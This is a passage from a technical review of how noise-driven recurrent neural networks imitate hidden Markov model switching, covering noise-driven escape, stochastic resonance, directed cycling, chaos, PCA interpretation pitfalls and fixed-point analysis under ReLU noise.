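The matching condition also explains why the period depends on the noise. Stronger noise can carry $x$ over a higher barrier, so the jump comes earlier and the loop shrinks. For $a=1.05$, $\sigma=0.2$ and $\alpha=1/10{,}000$, DeVille and colleagues predicted a period of 1.53 time units, and the period in their simulations was about 25% longer. When the noise variance doubles, their formulas give a period of 0.92, so the switching rate rises by about two-thirds, whereas the same doubling can speed up noise-driven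 escape twentyfold. *Stochastic periodic orbits in fast-slow systems with self-induced stochastic resonance* (Zhu and Nakao, 2021) matches distances instead of times, using the average velocity at which the system approaches the boundary it has to cross.

Regular switching requires an intermediate amount of noise. In *Noise-driven transition to quasi-deterministic limit cycle dynamics in excitable systems*, Muratov, Vanden-Eijnden and E simulated a model chemical reaction with one stable fixed point. When the noise intensity was well below 0.02, large excursions were rare and followed Poisson statistics. Between 0.05 and 0.5, they were nearly regular, and the interval between them shortened as the noise increased. Still stronger noise made them irregular again. A system whose noise-free dynamics have a single stable fixed point can therefore switch regularly or irregularly, depending on the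 noise intensity.

The theory predicts near-perfect regularity only in the limit where the fast and slow timescales are extremely far apart, so it would apply only loosely to the trained networks of Torre and colleagues. In the simulations of DeVille and colleagues, the intervals were much less regular at $\alpha=1/100$ than at $1/10{,}000$, and a network that updates in discrete steps and dwells for 20 of them can hardly have a ratio below $1/20$. The theory's error also shrinks very slowly as $\alpha$ falls. The small quantity that controls it is $1/\ln(1/\alpha)$, according to Muratov and colleagues, which is 0.11 at $\alpha=1/10{,}000$ and 0.33 at $1/20$. A trained network could therefore use a slow build-up and a fast release and still have quite variable dwell times. It would also have to divide its time equally between its two conditions, as the HMM does. With the settings above, the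 FitzHugh–Nagumo system spends about four-fifths of each cycle on the side with the fixed point.

Coherence resonance is a related effect with a different cause. It occurs only in a system just short of a Hopf bifurcation, the parameter value at which a fixed point loses its stability and a cycle appears. Noise then produces a cycle whose period barely depends on the noise. When DeVille and colleagues plotted $x$ against $y$, coherence resonance produced a clean loop with irregular timing, while self-induced stochastic resonance produced a ragged loop with much more regular timing. A clean loop in a plot of network activity is therefore poor evidence of regular switching.

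A slow process can also weaken stable states that would otherwise last. *Second-Order Dynamics in Noisy RNNs Produce Exploration and Temporal Compression in Replay* (Casco-Rodriguez, Krishna and Baraniuk, 2026) adds spike-frequency adaptation, a negative feedback that builds up while a unit is active, to noisy networks already trained to track position from velocity. The feedback weakens whatever attractor the network occupies, so the network's activity visits several attractors instead of staying in one. The build-up should make dwell times more regular than noise alone does. A plain RNN has no separate adaptation variable, but a slowly changing group of units could have the same effect.

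### Directed cycling among attractors

In the landscape model of noise-driven escape, the system moves between any two wells equally often in each direction over the long run, a property called detailed balance. A system that breaks detailed balance can visit its wells in a preferred order.

Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues designed such a process by adding a rotational term $\mathbf R$ to the downhill drift:

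$$d\mathbf y=\bigl(-\nabla V(\mathbf y)+\mathbf R(\mathbf y)\bigr)dt+\sigma\,d\mathbf w.$$

Without $\mathbf R$, the time the state spends near $\mathbf y$ is proportional to the Boltzmann density $\pi(\mathbf y)\propto\exp(-2V(\mathbf y)/\sigma^2)$. They directed $\mathbf R$ along a closed curve through the wells and chose its strength so that $\nabla\cdot(\mathbf R\pi)=0$, which leaves this density unchanged. $\mathbf R$ therefore changes the order in which the state visits the wells but not the share of time it spends in each.

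On the curve, the current's speed is inversely proportional to the density $\pi$, so the current is slow in the wells and fast on the ridges between them. At a barrier-to-noise ratio of 6, it is about 400 times as fast on a ridge as at the bottom of a well. Slow regions joined by fast, one-way passages can therefore arise without an excitable threshold. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues built versions with three, four and five wells into networks of 128 units, whose activity jumped between nearly constant levels.

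The strength of the current determines what the network does without noise. A weak current only shifts the stable points slightly, so the state still escapes them only with noise, and its dwell times should remain close to geometric. A strong enough current removes those points, so the state circulates at fairly regular intervals with or without noise.

Two latent states cannot have a preferred order, because every switch from 1s to 3s is followed by a switch back. There could still be a current inside the network if the hidden state went out along one path and returned along another. The FitzHugh–Nagumo cycle does this, since its two jumps occur at different values of $y$. The hidden state could therefore follow a directed cycle even if the output looks the same forwards and backwards.

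### Chaos as the random source

*Chaotic neural dynamics facilitate probabilistic computations through sampling* (Terada and Toyoizumi, 2024) showed that training can produce chaotic switching. The networks received uncertain evidence about the direction of an object from two groups of simulated sensory neurons. At each of 200 steps, the most strongly driven of five output neurons became active, which gave a sequence of discrete choices. Training compared the histogram of these choices with the exact probabilities from Bayes' theorem. The learning rule used random perturbations, but Terada and Toyoizumi turned these off after training, so the trained networks were deterministic.

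As the error fell, the largest Lyapunov exponent rose from negative to positive. This exponent measures the average rate at which neighbouring trajectories separate, and a positive value indicates chaos. A slight change in the starting state drastically altered the later activity but had little effect on the histogram of choices. The task did not constrain the order of the choices, so success at it does not show that chaos can produce a required distribution of dwell times. Terada and Toyoizumi also trained networks to sample the trajectory of a changing variable, which is closer to imitating an HMM.

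The design that Chaudhuri and Handebagh used to combine stored patterns with chaos has the weights

$$W=W_{\text{struct}}+g(t)\,W_{\text{rand}}.$$

Raising $g$ from zero lets chaos drive the network from one stored pattern to another, so $g$ acts much like noise strength. Chaudhuri and Handebagh argue that chaos suits large networks better than noise in single neurons does, because independent fluctuations tend to average out. This argument is weaker for a noise-driven generator, whose trained input weights can send the same fluctuation to many units. Deterministic chaos also can't explain the switching in the generators of Torre and colleagues, because their activity settles at a single fixed point when the noise stops.

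### Building a chosen process into a network

Noise-driven escape and directed cycling are descriptions of motion in a few dimensions, while a trained RNN may have 150 units. Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues give a procedure for putting one inside the other. It starts from a target process with $k$ dimensions,

$$d\mathbf y=\mathbf f(\mathbf y)\,dt+\sigma\,d\mathbf w,$$

and produces a network of $n$ units with internal states $\mathbf u$, recurrent weights $W$, constant input $\mathbf I$ and noise matrix $B$.

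1. Choose a flat subspace, $\mathbf u=\Gamma\mathbf y+\mathbf b$, where $\Gamma$ is an $n\times k$ matrix. For a two-dimensional target this is a plane in the $n$-dimensional state space.
2. Restrict the network to $W=\Gamma W_s$, $\mathbf I=\Gamma\mathbf I_s+\mathbf b$ and $B=\Gamma B_s$. The weights then have rank $k$ at most. Activity that starts in the subspace stays there, because neither the drift nor the noise can push it out, and activity that starts elsewhere decays towards it.
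3. Match the drift. Inside the subspace the network's drift is
$$\hat{\mathbf f}(\mathbf y)=-\mathbf y+W_s\tanh(\Gamma\mathbf y+\mathbf b)+\mathbf I_s.$$
Apart from the term $-\mathbf y$, this is the formula of a two-layer perceptron, a feedforward network with $k$ inputs, $n$ hidden units and $k$ outputs. With enough hidden units, such a perceptron can approximate any continuous function. Gradient descent can therefore fit $\hat{\mathbf f}$ to $\mathbf f$ point by point, without generating any sequences.
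4. Match the diffusion by adjusting $B_s$ until $B_sB_s^{\top}=\sigma^2I_k$, where $I_k$ is the identity matrix. This makes the noise equally strong in every direction of the subspace.
5. Assemble $W$, $\mathbf I$ and $B$ from the fitted parts and run the recurrent network.

For 128 units, a two-dimensional target and two noise sources, the procedure adjusts 646 numbers, although $W$ alone has 16,384 entries.

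Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues then split the weights $W$ into a symmetric and an asymmetric part to see which motion each produces. Weights are symmetric if unit $i$ affects unit $j$ as strongly as $j$ affects $i$. John Hopfield showed that a network of this kind with symmetric weights can only move downhill on an energy surface until it stops, so sustained rotation without noise requires asymmetric weights. For the symmetric part, the team chose the symmetric matrix closest to $W$ that keeps the activity inside the subspace, and they assigned the remainder to the asymmetric part. The usual method, averaging $W$ with its transpose, would let each part push the activity out of the subspace.

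In a network that cycled among three wells, the asymmetric weights were much larger than the symmetric ones. But across different target processes, the degree of asymmetry did not appear to follow the entropy production rate, which measures how far a process is from being reversible in time. Asymmetric weights therefore suggest that there is a directed current, but they don't reliably indicate how strong it is.

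The procedure relies on continuous time and on noise added outside the nonlinearity, while the generators of Torre and colleagues update in discrete steps and pass their noise through ReLU. Whether training gives such networks low-rank weights has to be measured.

### Which recurrent circuits can sample

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive probabilistic sampling in recurrent neural networks*, studied what a noisy recurrent circuit needs in order to sample from a complex distribution $p(\mathbf x)$. Their analysis rests on the score, $\nabla\log p(\mathbf x)$, which points towards more probable values. A process that follows the score while receiving noise,

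$$d\mathbf x=\nabla\log p(\mathbf x)\,dt+\sqrt2\,d\mathbf w,$$

eventually visits every region in proportion to its probability. This is Langevin sampling. A circuit whose drift can approximate any score can therefore sample from any distribution.

Chen and colleagues proved that a common kind of network, in which the synaptic currents of all the units together make up the sample, cannot do this. The drift in such a network has to be a combination of the currents, their nonlinear transforms and constants. If the score contains a component that no such combination can produce, the error is at least as large as that component, whatever the weights. They also argue that a version based on firing rates is not a universal approximator, because it has only as many nonlinear functions as units.

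Separate output units remove the limit. Chen and colleagues proved that such units, reading from a large enough recurrent reservoir, can approximate the score with an average squared error as small as desired. The theorem covers smooth, positive densities whose tails fall off at least exponentially and whose scores grow no faster than some power of the distance from the origin. The rank of the recurrent weight matrix only needs to equal the number of outputs, however large the reservoir.

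A distribution with peaks at $-1$ and $1$ illustrates the difference. With ReLU units, the networks without a reservoir could fit the score only crudely, with straight segments, and they sampled from the wrong distribution. The reservoir network reproduced both peaks. A tanh network without a reservoir would also have succeeded, because this score is a combination of $x$ and a tanh function. Two peaks therefore do not always require a reservoir, although networks without one are limited in the complex distributions they can sample from in general.

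To link sampling ability to the score, Chen and colleagues assume that any rotational flow of probability runs at right angles to the gradient of $p$. This is guaranteed only near fixed points. The positive theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

Torre and colleagues' generators have the favourable layout, with 150 hidden units feeding three logits. But the theorem covers only the distribution of a network's outputs, and an HMM also specifies when the output switches. For example, multiplying the drift by four and doubling the noise amplitude leaves the distribution unchanged but makes every switch four times as frequent. To guarantee the right timing, a construction has to match both the drift and the diffusion, as Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues' procedure does.

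### Predictions for trained networks

A researcher can count the fixed points with the noise off, collect a histogram of dwell times with the noise on, and repeat the simulation at several noise strengths. If noise-driven escape causes the switching, the logarithm of the switching rate plotted against $1/\sigma^2$ should be close to a straight line with slope $-2\Delta V$.

A fixed-point count alone is weak evidence, because noise that passes through ReLU can create or remove slow regions. The dwell-time distribution is also ambiguous, since a chaotic network may produce nearly geometric dwell times if its activity decorrelates much faster than its output switches. The table gives the typical prediction of each mechanism, with separate entries for directed cycling at different current strengths.

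| Mechanism | Fixed points without noise | Dwell-time distribution | Switching rate as noise increases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-driven escape | One stable point per latent state, with saddles between them | Close to geometric, with a standard deviation about equal to the mean | Rises exponentially from zero; about twentyfold when the variance doubles at a barrier-to-noise ratio of 6 |
| Self-induced stochastic resonance | One stable point | Peaked around the mean, more sharply when fast and slow parts are further apart | Rare, irregular switches at first, then regular ones that speed up moderately, then loss of regularity |
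| Directed cycling, weak current | One stable point per attractor | Close to geometric, with a preferred order of visits | Rises steeply, as in noise-driven escape |
| Directed cycling, strong current | No stable points on the cycle | Peaked around the mean | Already above zero without noise, and changes little while noise is weak |
| Deterministic chaos | No stable point that captures the activity | Depends on the weights; can be close to geometric | Already above zero without noise; the gain of the recurrent weights controls it |

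## Population activity in networks driven by noise

After a switch, activity returns by the same route in noise-driven escape but by a different route in an excitable cycle. Torre and colleagues plotted the hidden states of their trained networks and found one-way loops. But no two runs of such a network are the same, and some common ways of combining runs hide the route the activity takes.

### Combining runs that never agree

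Averaging over runs would erase the switches. Torre and colleagues instead used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. It starts from the covariance matrix

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^{\top},$$

where the sum covers all $n$ recorded hidden states and $\bar h$ is their mean. The eigenvectors of $C$ are the principal components, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component. Plotting the first two components reduces 150 numbers per step to two.

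In a noisy network, the leading principal components tend to lie along directions in which noise persists. If a deviation is multiplied by $\lambda$ at each step while fresh noise of variance $s^2$ arrives, the variance settles at $s^2/(1-\lambda^2)$. For $\lambda=0.95$ that is about ten times $s^2$, while a direction without memory has variance $s^2$. A slow build-up of noise should therefore be easy to see in the leading components, but brief activity in a few units may add too little variance to appear there.

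Torre and colleagues coloured each point by its dominant (highest) logit. The colours show which symbol the network favours at each point, but they are poor evidence of separate regions. The logits are linear functions of the hidden state, so flat surfaces divide the state space into one connected block per symbol, and even an unstructured cloud of points would split into distinct patches of colour.

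Contours of the density show where the activity spends its time, but not the order in which it visits those places. A two-dimensional linear system illustrates the problem:

$$h_{t+1}=r\,R_\theta h_t+s\,w_t.$$

Here $R_\theta$ rotates the state by an angle $\theta$, $r=0.95$ pulls it towards zero, and $w_t$ is Gaussian noise drawn afresh at each step. The density settles into the same round Gaussian for every value of $\theta$, so we can't tell from it whether the state rotates steadily or only fluctuates randomly. Even knowing how the density changes over time may not be enough. In *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances*, Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues (2024) studied three systems, one with two stable points, one with a line attractor and one with a single stable point. They adjusted the inputs and the noise so that all three had the same mean and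 covariance at every time step. Only measures that related activity at different times could tell the systems apart.

Arrows of average flow restore the order in time. The average next step is a slightly misleading choice for these arrows, because it includes the pull back towards the middle. Taking half the difference between the average next position and the average previous one removes that pull:

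$$v(h)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\bigl[h_{t+1}-h_{t-1}\mid h_t=h\bigr].$$

This quantity is zero everywhere if the process looks the same when run backwards. In the linear example, it gives arrows that circle the centre whenever $\theta$ makes the system rotate.

### One-way orbits with slow regions

In the networks of Torre and colleagues, noise pushed activity away from a single fixed point and the recurrent weights pulled it back, so that it circulated in one direction along closed orbits. The network trained on the running example had two slow regions on its orbit, one where it was most likely to output 1 and one where it was most likely to output 3. Activity moved quickly between these regions, and the symbol probabilities changed sharply during each passage. Neither the separate resting states nor the shared route of the landscape model appeared.

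One-way circulation alone would be weak evidence of an orbit, because the linear example also circulates under noise but comes to rest at a single fixed point without it. With $\theta=9°$, a full turn takes 40 steps, as long as two average dwells in the running HMM. *How limit cycles and quasi-cycles are related in systems with intrinsic noise* (Boland, Galla and McKane, 2008) compares such noise-driven oscillations, called quasi-cycles, with limit cycles. A limit cycle is a closed path that a system follows without noise and returns to after a small disturbance. Noise can shift the system freely along a limit cycle, but a restoring pull keeps it close to the path. *Experimental metrics for detection of detailed balance violation* (2018) reports loops in a noise-driven physical system, where fluctuations carried the state away from rest by one path and it relaxed back by another.

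The slow regions are therefore an essential part of the evidence. A stable linear system with Gaussian noise has a density with a single central peak, whereas a network that lingers in two places should have two peaks with a dip between them. The orbits that Torre and colleagues describe fit the two-peaked case better. They are not limit cycles of the noise-free network, because that network doesn't cycle.

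### Longer chains and the tilt of the readout

Torre and colleagues found no additional slow regions in networks trained on chains of three, four or five latent states, although one region per state might be expected. Instead, the readout axes, the three directions in state space that determine the logits, tilted further out of the plane of the orbit as the chain grew longer. The team measured this in three networks for each chain and concluded that the networks represent finer gradations of probability by adjusting the readout.

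The geometry is simple. If the hidden state moves by $\Delta$, a logit with readout vector $a$ changes by

$$a\cdot\Delta=\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\cos\varphi,$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two. When the readout tilts away from the plane, the same trip round the orbit changes the logits less, and the symbol probabilities become less extreme. Shorter readout vectors or a smaller orbit would have the same effect.

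Less extreme probabilities are also what a network would need if it imitated a long chain with only two internal conditions. Like the three-state chain, the four- and five-state chains each have a two-state HMM that matches the frequencies of their symbols, pairs and triples:

| Latent states in the chain | Switching probability of the matching two-state HMM | Odds of the favoured symbol against the opposite one | Difference between their logits |
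|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.050 | unlimited | as large as possible |
| 3 | 0.112 | 9.9 to 1 | 2.29 |
| 4 | 0.107 | 6.8 to 1 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 0.089 | 5.7 to 1 | 1.74 |

The required difference shrinks as the chain grows, in line with the increasing tilt. The networks may therefore have learned two-state approximations of the longer chains, without representing the inner latent states. The coloured plots can't show whether they did, because the middle state of the three-state chain emits 1 and 3 equally often, so it has no dominant symbol and no colour of its own. A histogram of the logit differences would be more informative, because if a network represented the middle state, the difference should be near zero about a third of the time.

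This kind of plot can miss the output when the readout is tilted. Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to produce an output that rotated clockwise or anticlockwise on command. Networks that started with small output weights had "aligned" dynamics, and their two leading components were enough to reconstruct the output almost perfectly ($R^2=0.99$). Networks that started with large output weights had "oblique" dynamics. Their two leading components captured almost none of the output ($R^2=0.005$), and a good reconstruction required eight components. Activity in the leading plane of an oblique network even rotated in the same direction for both commands, although the outputs rotated in opposite directions.

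Torre and colleagues drew the starting weights for all the chains from the same range, so the initial size of the weights cannot explain the trend across chains. But the more the readout tilts away from the plane of the first two principal components, the less we can infer about the output from an orbit in that plane. Reconstructing the logits from those two components, as Schuessler and colleagues did, would measure how much of the output the plots leave out.

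### Several orbits in richer models

In the first three principal components, the activity of the network trained on the fully connected HMM moved among several slow regions along different orbits. To separate the orbits, Torre and colleagues ran a second PCA, within the space of the first, separately on the activity belonging to each pair of slow regions. This gave three planes, each with a loop like the one in the two-state network. They concluded that the network reuses one motif for every pair of regions.

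Part of this picture results from selecting pairs of regions. Two well-separated clusters of points will usually lie at opposite ends of the first component, whatever connects them. Restricting the data to a pair also removes longer paths, such as a cycle through all three regions. A network whose activity often followed such a cycle could still produce three tidy two-region plots.

Circulation within each plane is better evidence, because PCA ignores the order of the data and so has no bias towards one-way motion. If the network returned by the same route, the outward and return paths would coincide in these planes as well. Counting how often each sequence of three regions occurs would show whether the pairwise orbits combine freely.

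For the ring of four latent states, Torre and colleagues show two such planes, although the ring has four pairs of neighbours. With three symbols, at least two of the four states must favour the same symbol. If those two states are opposite each other on the ring and the network has merged them into a single slow region, two orbits are enough to connect all the slow regions. These regions would then correspond to favoured symbols rather than latent states.

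### Missed rotations and spurious curves

PCA ranks directions by variance, and rotation may have very little of it. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous brain-wide rotational dynamics constrain cue-evoked behavior*, analysed recordings from across the cortex of 25 mice. At rest, the first two principal components contained 87% of the variance but showed only weak circulation. Another plane, with 0.6% of the variance, showed a strong clockwise current. They found it by searching for the plane with the most consistent angular current,

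$$j=x_1\dot x_2-x_2\dot x_1,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the coordinates relative to the centre of the data. The sign of $j$ gives the direction of rotation. Their score divides the squared average of the accumulated current by its variance, so it works on individual noisy trials without averaging them first.

Anyone who searches for rotation will find some in almost any data, so the plane needs an independent test. In the mice, the activity's position in this plane when a sound was played helped predict whether the animal would pull a lever in response. This plane gave better predictions than nearly all of 2,000 random planes, even though Chen, Xu and colleagues had chosen it using only activity at rest. For the generators, a researcher could choose the plane using half of the runs and measure the current in the rest. Torre and colleagues do not state in their text how much variance their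 planes contain, so it is unclear how much of the activity lies outside them.

PCA can also produce smooth curves from data with no such structure. According to *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018), the first two components of a long random walk in very many dimensions follow $\cos(\pi t/n)$ and $\cos(2\pi t/n)$, up to scale, so plotting one against the other gives a parabola. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's related finding that PCA extracts oscillations from signals that are merely smooth and shifted in time. These effects are most worrying in short recordings. They would not explain the activity Torre and colleagues describe, which goes round the same loop many times in the same direction.

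### How orbits appear during training

Torre and colleagues repeated the plots at successive stages of training. At first, the activity settled at a single resting state. A brief unstable phase followed, and then the orbits appeared. Soon afterwards, the rate of switching between slow regions reached its final value. All six networks they examined went through these stages, and the second drop in the loss coincided with the unstable phase. They take this to confirm that the networks reduce their loss by forming orbits.

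Theoretical work supports a connection between changes in dynamics and changes in loss. A bifurcation is a qualitative change in a system's behaviour as its parameters vary, such as the disappearance of a stable point. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) proves that certain bifurcations in a class of ReLU networks make the gradient explode or vanish. If a stable point or cycle moves off to infinity as one of its eigenvalues approaches 1, the gradient grows without limit. If the point or cycle instead collides with a boundary where a unit switches on or off, and its behaviour changes as a result, the gradient vanishes. A vanishing gradient could produce a plateau like the one before the second drop.

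But Torre and colleagues did not identify which bifurcation their networks went through, if any. A Hopf bifurcation typically leaves a cycle that continues without noise. These networks circulated only under noise, so either something else must have happened or the initial instability must have disappeared again. Eisenmann and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds the exact fixed points and cycles of a ReLU network, up to a chosen cycle length. Running it on copies of the networks saved throughout training could show what changed around the second drop in the loss. The orbits probably help to reduce the loss, since they appeared around the same time as the drop, but another change in the weights could have caused both the orbits and the drop.

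### Loops without a chosen plane

An older method avoids choosing a single plane. Brennan, Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *One dimensional approximations of neuronal dynamics reveal computational strategy* that activity may follow different directions in different parts of state space, so any one projection will obscure some of them. Their method, LOOPER, first estimates the probability that each recorded state leads to each of the others. It then merges states with similar futures and groups repeated sequences of the merged states into one-dimensional paths that can branch and join.

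In a noisy RNN trained on a working-memory task, LOOPER reconstructed the activity with an $R^2$ of 0.99, and its paths corresponded closely to the stable fixed points found by a conventional analysis. LOOPER found no paths in an untrained network. It could show whether the outward and return routes of a noise-driven generator remain separate in the full state space. Its main assumption is that each state usually leads to just one other, which suits the fast passages but is doubtful in the slow regions, where the state may linger for a random time before moving on.

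The most recent report of cycles in trained recurrent networks, *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), concerns a different kind of input. It studied networks that choose actions in mazes and video games. Each network played the same level repeatedly, keeping its hidden state when the game restarted after each episode. Once the network had learned the level, its hidden state traced a closed loop. This happened in three types of recurrent network and under two training methods.

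Li and colleagues also checked the loops in the full state space. The hidden state returned to within about 0.00001 of its starting point after one period, so the projection had not created the loops. After a disturbance, the activity usually returned to its loop quickly. Recovery took much longer in *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, two games in which enemies or prey keep moving and the observations repeat less regularly.

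The repeating input explains much of this. Suppose that the update brings any two hidden states closer by a factor of at least $\lambda<1$ at each step, as long as both receive the same observations. If $S$ is the combined effect of one episode of $T$ steps, then

$$\lVert S(h)-S(h')\rVert\le\lambda^{T}\lVert h-h'\rVert.$$

When the observations repeat exactly, every starting state in the region where this holds converges to a single loop of period $T$, even if the network has no rhythm of its own. Li and colleagues argue that the network still has to learn these loops, because its actions must recreate the observations that drive it. To test this, they replayed recorded observations to the network from 100,000 random hidden states. Most of the resulting stable loops produced the wrong actions, so they could not have sustained themselves in the real game.

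A noise-driven generator receives no repeating input, so its hidden state has no fixed period after which it should return to the same point. The cycles reported by Li and colleagues are therefore weak evidence that random switching also depends on cycles. However, their replay test also applies to noise-driven generators. A researcher could feed one recorded noise sequence to many copies of a generator that start at different points on the orbit. If the copies converge on a common path, the noise determines when they switch, and the starting point soon stops mattering.

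## Fixed points and linearisation under constant noise

Without noise, the generators of Torre and colleagues settled to a single fixed point from every random starting state, however many latent states the target HMM had. The standard method would therefore return one point with one linear approximation, and a stable linear system has no separate slow regions to switch between. Torre and colleagues instead took measurements at the states that the noisy network visits. An alternative is to include the average effect of the noise when defining a fixed point.

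### Why there is only one fixed point

The networks that Torre and colleagues define could not have produced a landscape with a stable point for each latent state. Without input, the update is $F(h)=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh)$, with no constant (bias) term. Doubling the input to a ReLU unit doubles its output or leaves it at zero, so for any positive number $c$

$$F(ch)=c\,F(h).$$

Zero is always a fixed point of this rule. If another state $h^*$ were a fixed point, every positive multiple of it would be too, so the rule cannot have several separate stable points. Such a line of fixed points requires an eigenvalue of exactly 1, and a tiny change in the weights would make activity along it die away or grow without limit.

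The same argument rules out an isolated limit cycle, because any cycle would have larger and smaller copies. This helps explain why the instability that Torre and colleagues saw during training did not last. If the resting state of such a network is unstable, activity can grow without limit, but it can't settle into a cycle of a definite size.

The single fixed point therefore follows from the architecture, and we can infer little from it about what the network learned in training. A ReLU network with a bias or a constant input can have several stable points, and the tanh networks that Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues built do have several.

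Linearisation also fails at this fixed point. Every unit has a pre-activation (its total input before ReLU) of exactly zero, where the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, so the Jacobian does not exist. Torre and colleagues set the slope to 0 unless the pre-activation is positive. This makes the whole Jacobian zero at the fixed point, which wrongly implies that any small disturbance vanishes in one step. A disturbance $\delta$ actually becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(W\delta)$ after one step and may take many steps to die away.

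Searching for fixed points without noise is still common. For example, *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) sets both input and noise to zero to find the fixed points of its networks.

### Residency times and three zones

Torre and colleagues started short runs from many of the states that the network visits, with the input noise on. For each state they measured three quantities:

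- The residency time is the average number of steps before a different logit becomes dominant.
- The sign-change count is the number of times the dominant logit turns from rising to falling, or back, before that happens. A low count means that the activity is heading somewhere.
- The number of unstable directions comes from the eigenvalues of the Jacobian at that state.

They then divided the state space into three zones by residency time:

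| Zone | Residency time | Sign changes | Unstable directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow region | above 8 steps | 5 to 20 | almost none |
| Kick-zone | 2 to 8 steps | about 2 to 4 | a few |
| Transition | below 2 steps | fewer than 1 | fewer than in the kick-zone |

The kick-zone lies at the edge of a slow region. According to Torre and colleagues, noise in this zone determines whether a switch begins, and once the activity has crossed the zone, it moves almost deterministically to the next slow region. They found similar zones in networks trained on each of their HMM types.

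To test this account, they started 30 runs from a single state and varied how much of the noise differed between runs. With identical noise, the runs coincide by construction. With partly or wholly independent noise, runs from a slow region spread apart, and some crossed the kick-zone while others turned back. Runs from a transition region stayed close together. This is good evidence that noise determines when a switch starts but has little effect on its course.

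The residency time measures slowness only indirectly, because it depends on the output. Just after the dominant logit changes, the next change is probably far off, so the state counts as part of a slow region even though activity may still be moving fast.

Residency times also can't show whether a network represents the inner latent states of a long chain. The five-state HMM stays in a latent state for an average of about two steps at most, but takes an average of 12.7 steps to get from one end to a state that favours the opposite symbol. A network that represented all five latent states would therefore also have residency times above 8.

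Very different situations can also produce the same average residency time. An average of 5 could mean that every run leaves after about five steps, or that four runs in five leave after one step and the fifth falls back and stays for 21. Noise determines whether a switch begins in the second case but not the first, so the spread of the times matters as much as their mean.

Even with a clear spread, the zones would not identify the mechanism, because a ball that noise pushes between two wells would produce similar zones. The ball has long residency times at the bottom of each well, where disturbances shrink, and shorter ones near the top of the barrier, where one direction is unstable. The one-way circulation of the activity is stronger evidence for an excitable cycle.

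Residency times could, however, settle how regularly the two-state networks switch, which the published output statistics leave open. During a dwell of $n$ steps, the time remaining counts down from $n$ to 1. Averaged over all the states in a long run, the residency time is therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb E[n^2]}{2\,\mathbb E[n]}+\frac12.$$

From a randomly chosen step, the average wait until the next switch is 20 steps for the two-state HMM, 15 for a process that must pass through two equal stages before it switches, and 10.5 for one that switches every 20 steps, although all three have the same mean dwell time. Torre and colleagues already have the measurements needed to calculate this average, if their short runs were long enough to reach the next switch.

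### Counting unstable directions

Torre and colleagues convert each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the Jacobian so that it can be read as in continuous time, where contraction corresponds to a negative real part instead of a magnitude below 1. They print the formula

$$m(\lambda)=\frac{1+\lambda}{1-\lambda},\qquad \operatorname{Re} m(\lambda)=\frac{1-|\lambda|^2}{|1-\lambda|^2}.$$

The expression for the real part follows from the first formula and is positive when $|\lambda|<1$. The table that Torre and colleagues give beside the formula has the signs the other way round. For example, the formula takes the contracting eigenvalue 0.5 to 3 and the expanding eigenvalue 1.2 to $-11$.

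Putting a minus sign in front of the printed formula corrects the sign, but $(\lambda-1)/(\lambda+1)$ is a better choice because it also keeps the eigenvalues of slow directions close to zero, as in continuous time. It maps $\lambda=0.99$ to $-0.005$, whereas the printed formula with a minus sign maps it to $-199$.

The error is probably only in the printed formula. Every silent unit gives the Jacobian an eigenvalue of 0, which the formula turns into 1. If Torre and colleagues had used the formula to count positive real parts, each silent unit would have added an unstable direction, but they report almost no unstable directions in the slow regions. Counting the eigenvalues with $|\lambda|>1$ gives the intended number without any conversion.

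The count itself is only a rough guide, because the network moves on and its Jacobian changes at every step. Consider two possible Jacobians:

$$J_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\2&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both Jacobians have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue, so each looks stable. But if the network alternates between them, some disturbances grow about 4.5-fold every two steps. The Jacobian also depends on the noise, since a unit near its threshold may be active for some draws but not others. Multiplying the Jacobians along a run would give the actual growth of a small disturbance under that noise.

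### How noise moves a fixed point

A network under constant noise never stays in one state. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (Eckstein and Srinivasan, 2026) therefore uses "fixed point" to mean the average of the stationary distribution near a point attractor. This average can move with the noise level.

Additive noise does not move the fixed point of a linear network. *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) gives the exact distribution of the activity in such a network, and the noise affects only its covariance. Noise still affects what the network learns. In this theory, training from small initial weights favours the less noisy directions, and when the noise is very strong, the best solution can be a network that does nothing.

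With ReLU, noise does move the average. Suppose a unit receives a mean input $\mu$ plus Gaussian noise $\sigma s$, where $s$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Let $\varphi$ be the density of $s$ and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. The output is zero whenever $s$ is below $-\mu/\sigma$, so the average output is

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu+\sigma s)]=\int_{-\mu/\sigma}^{\infty}(\mu+\sigma s)\,\varphi(s)\,ds=\mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

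The first term follows from the symmetry of the Gaussian, and the second from the fact that $s\,\varphi(s)$ is the derivative of $-\varphi(s)$. At $\mu=0$ the average is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$, even though the output would be zero without noise.

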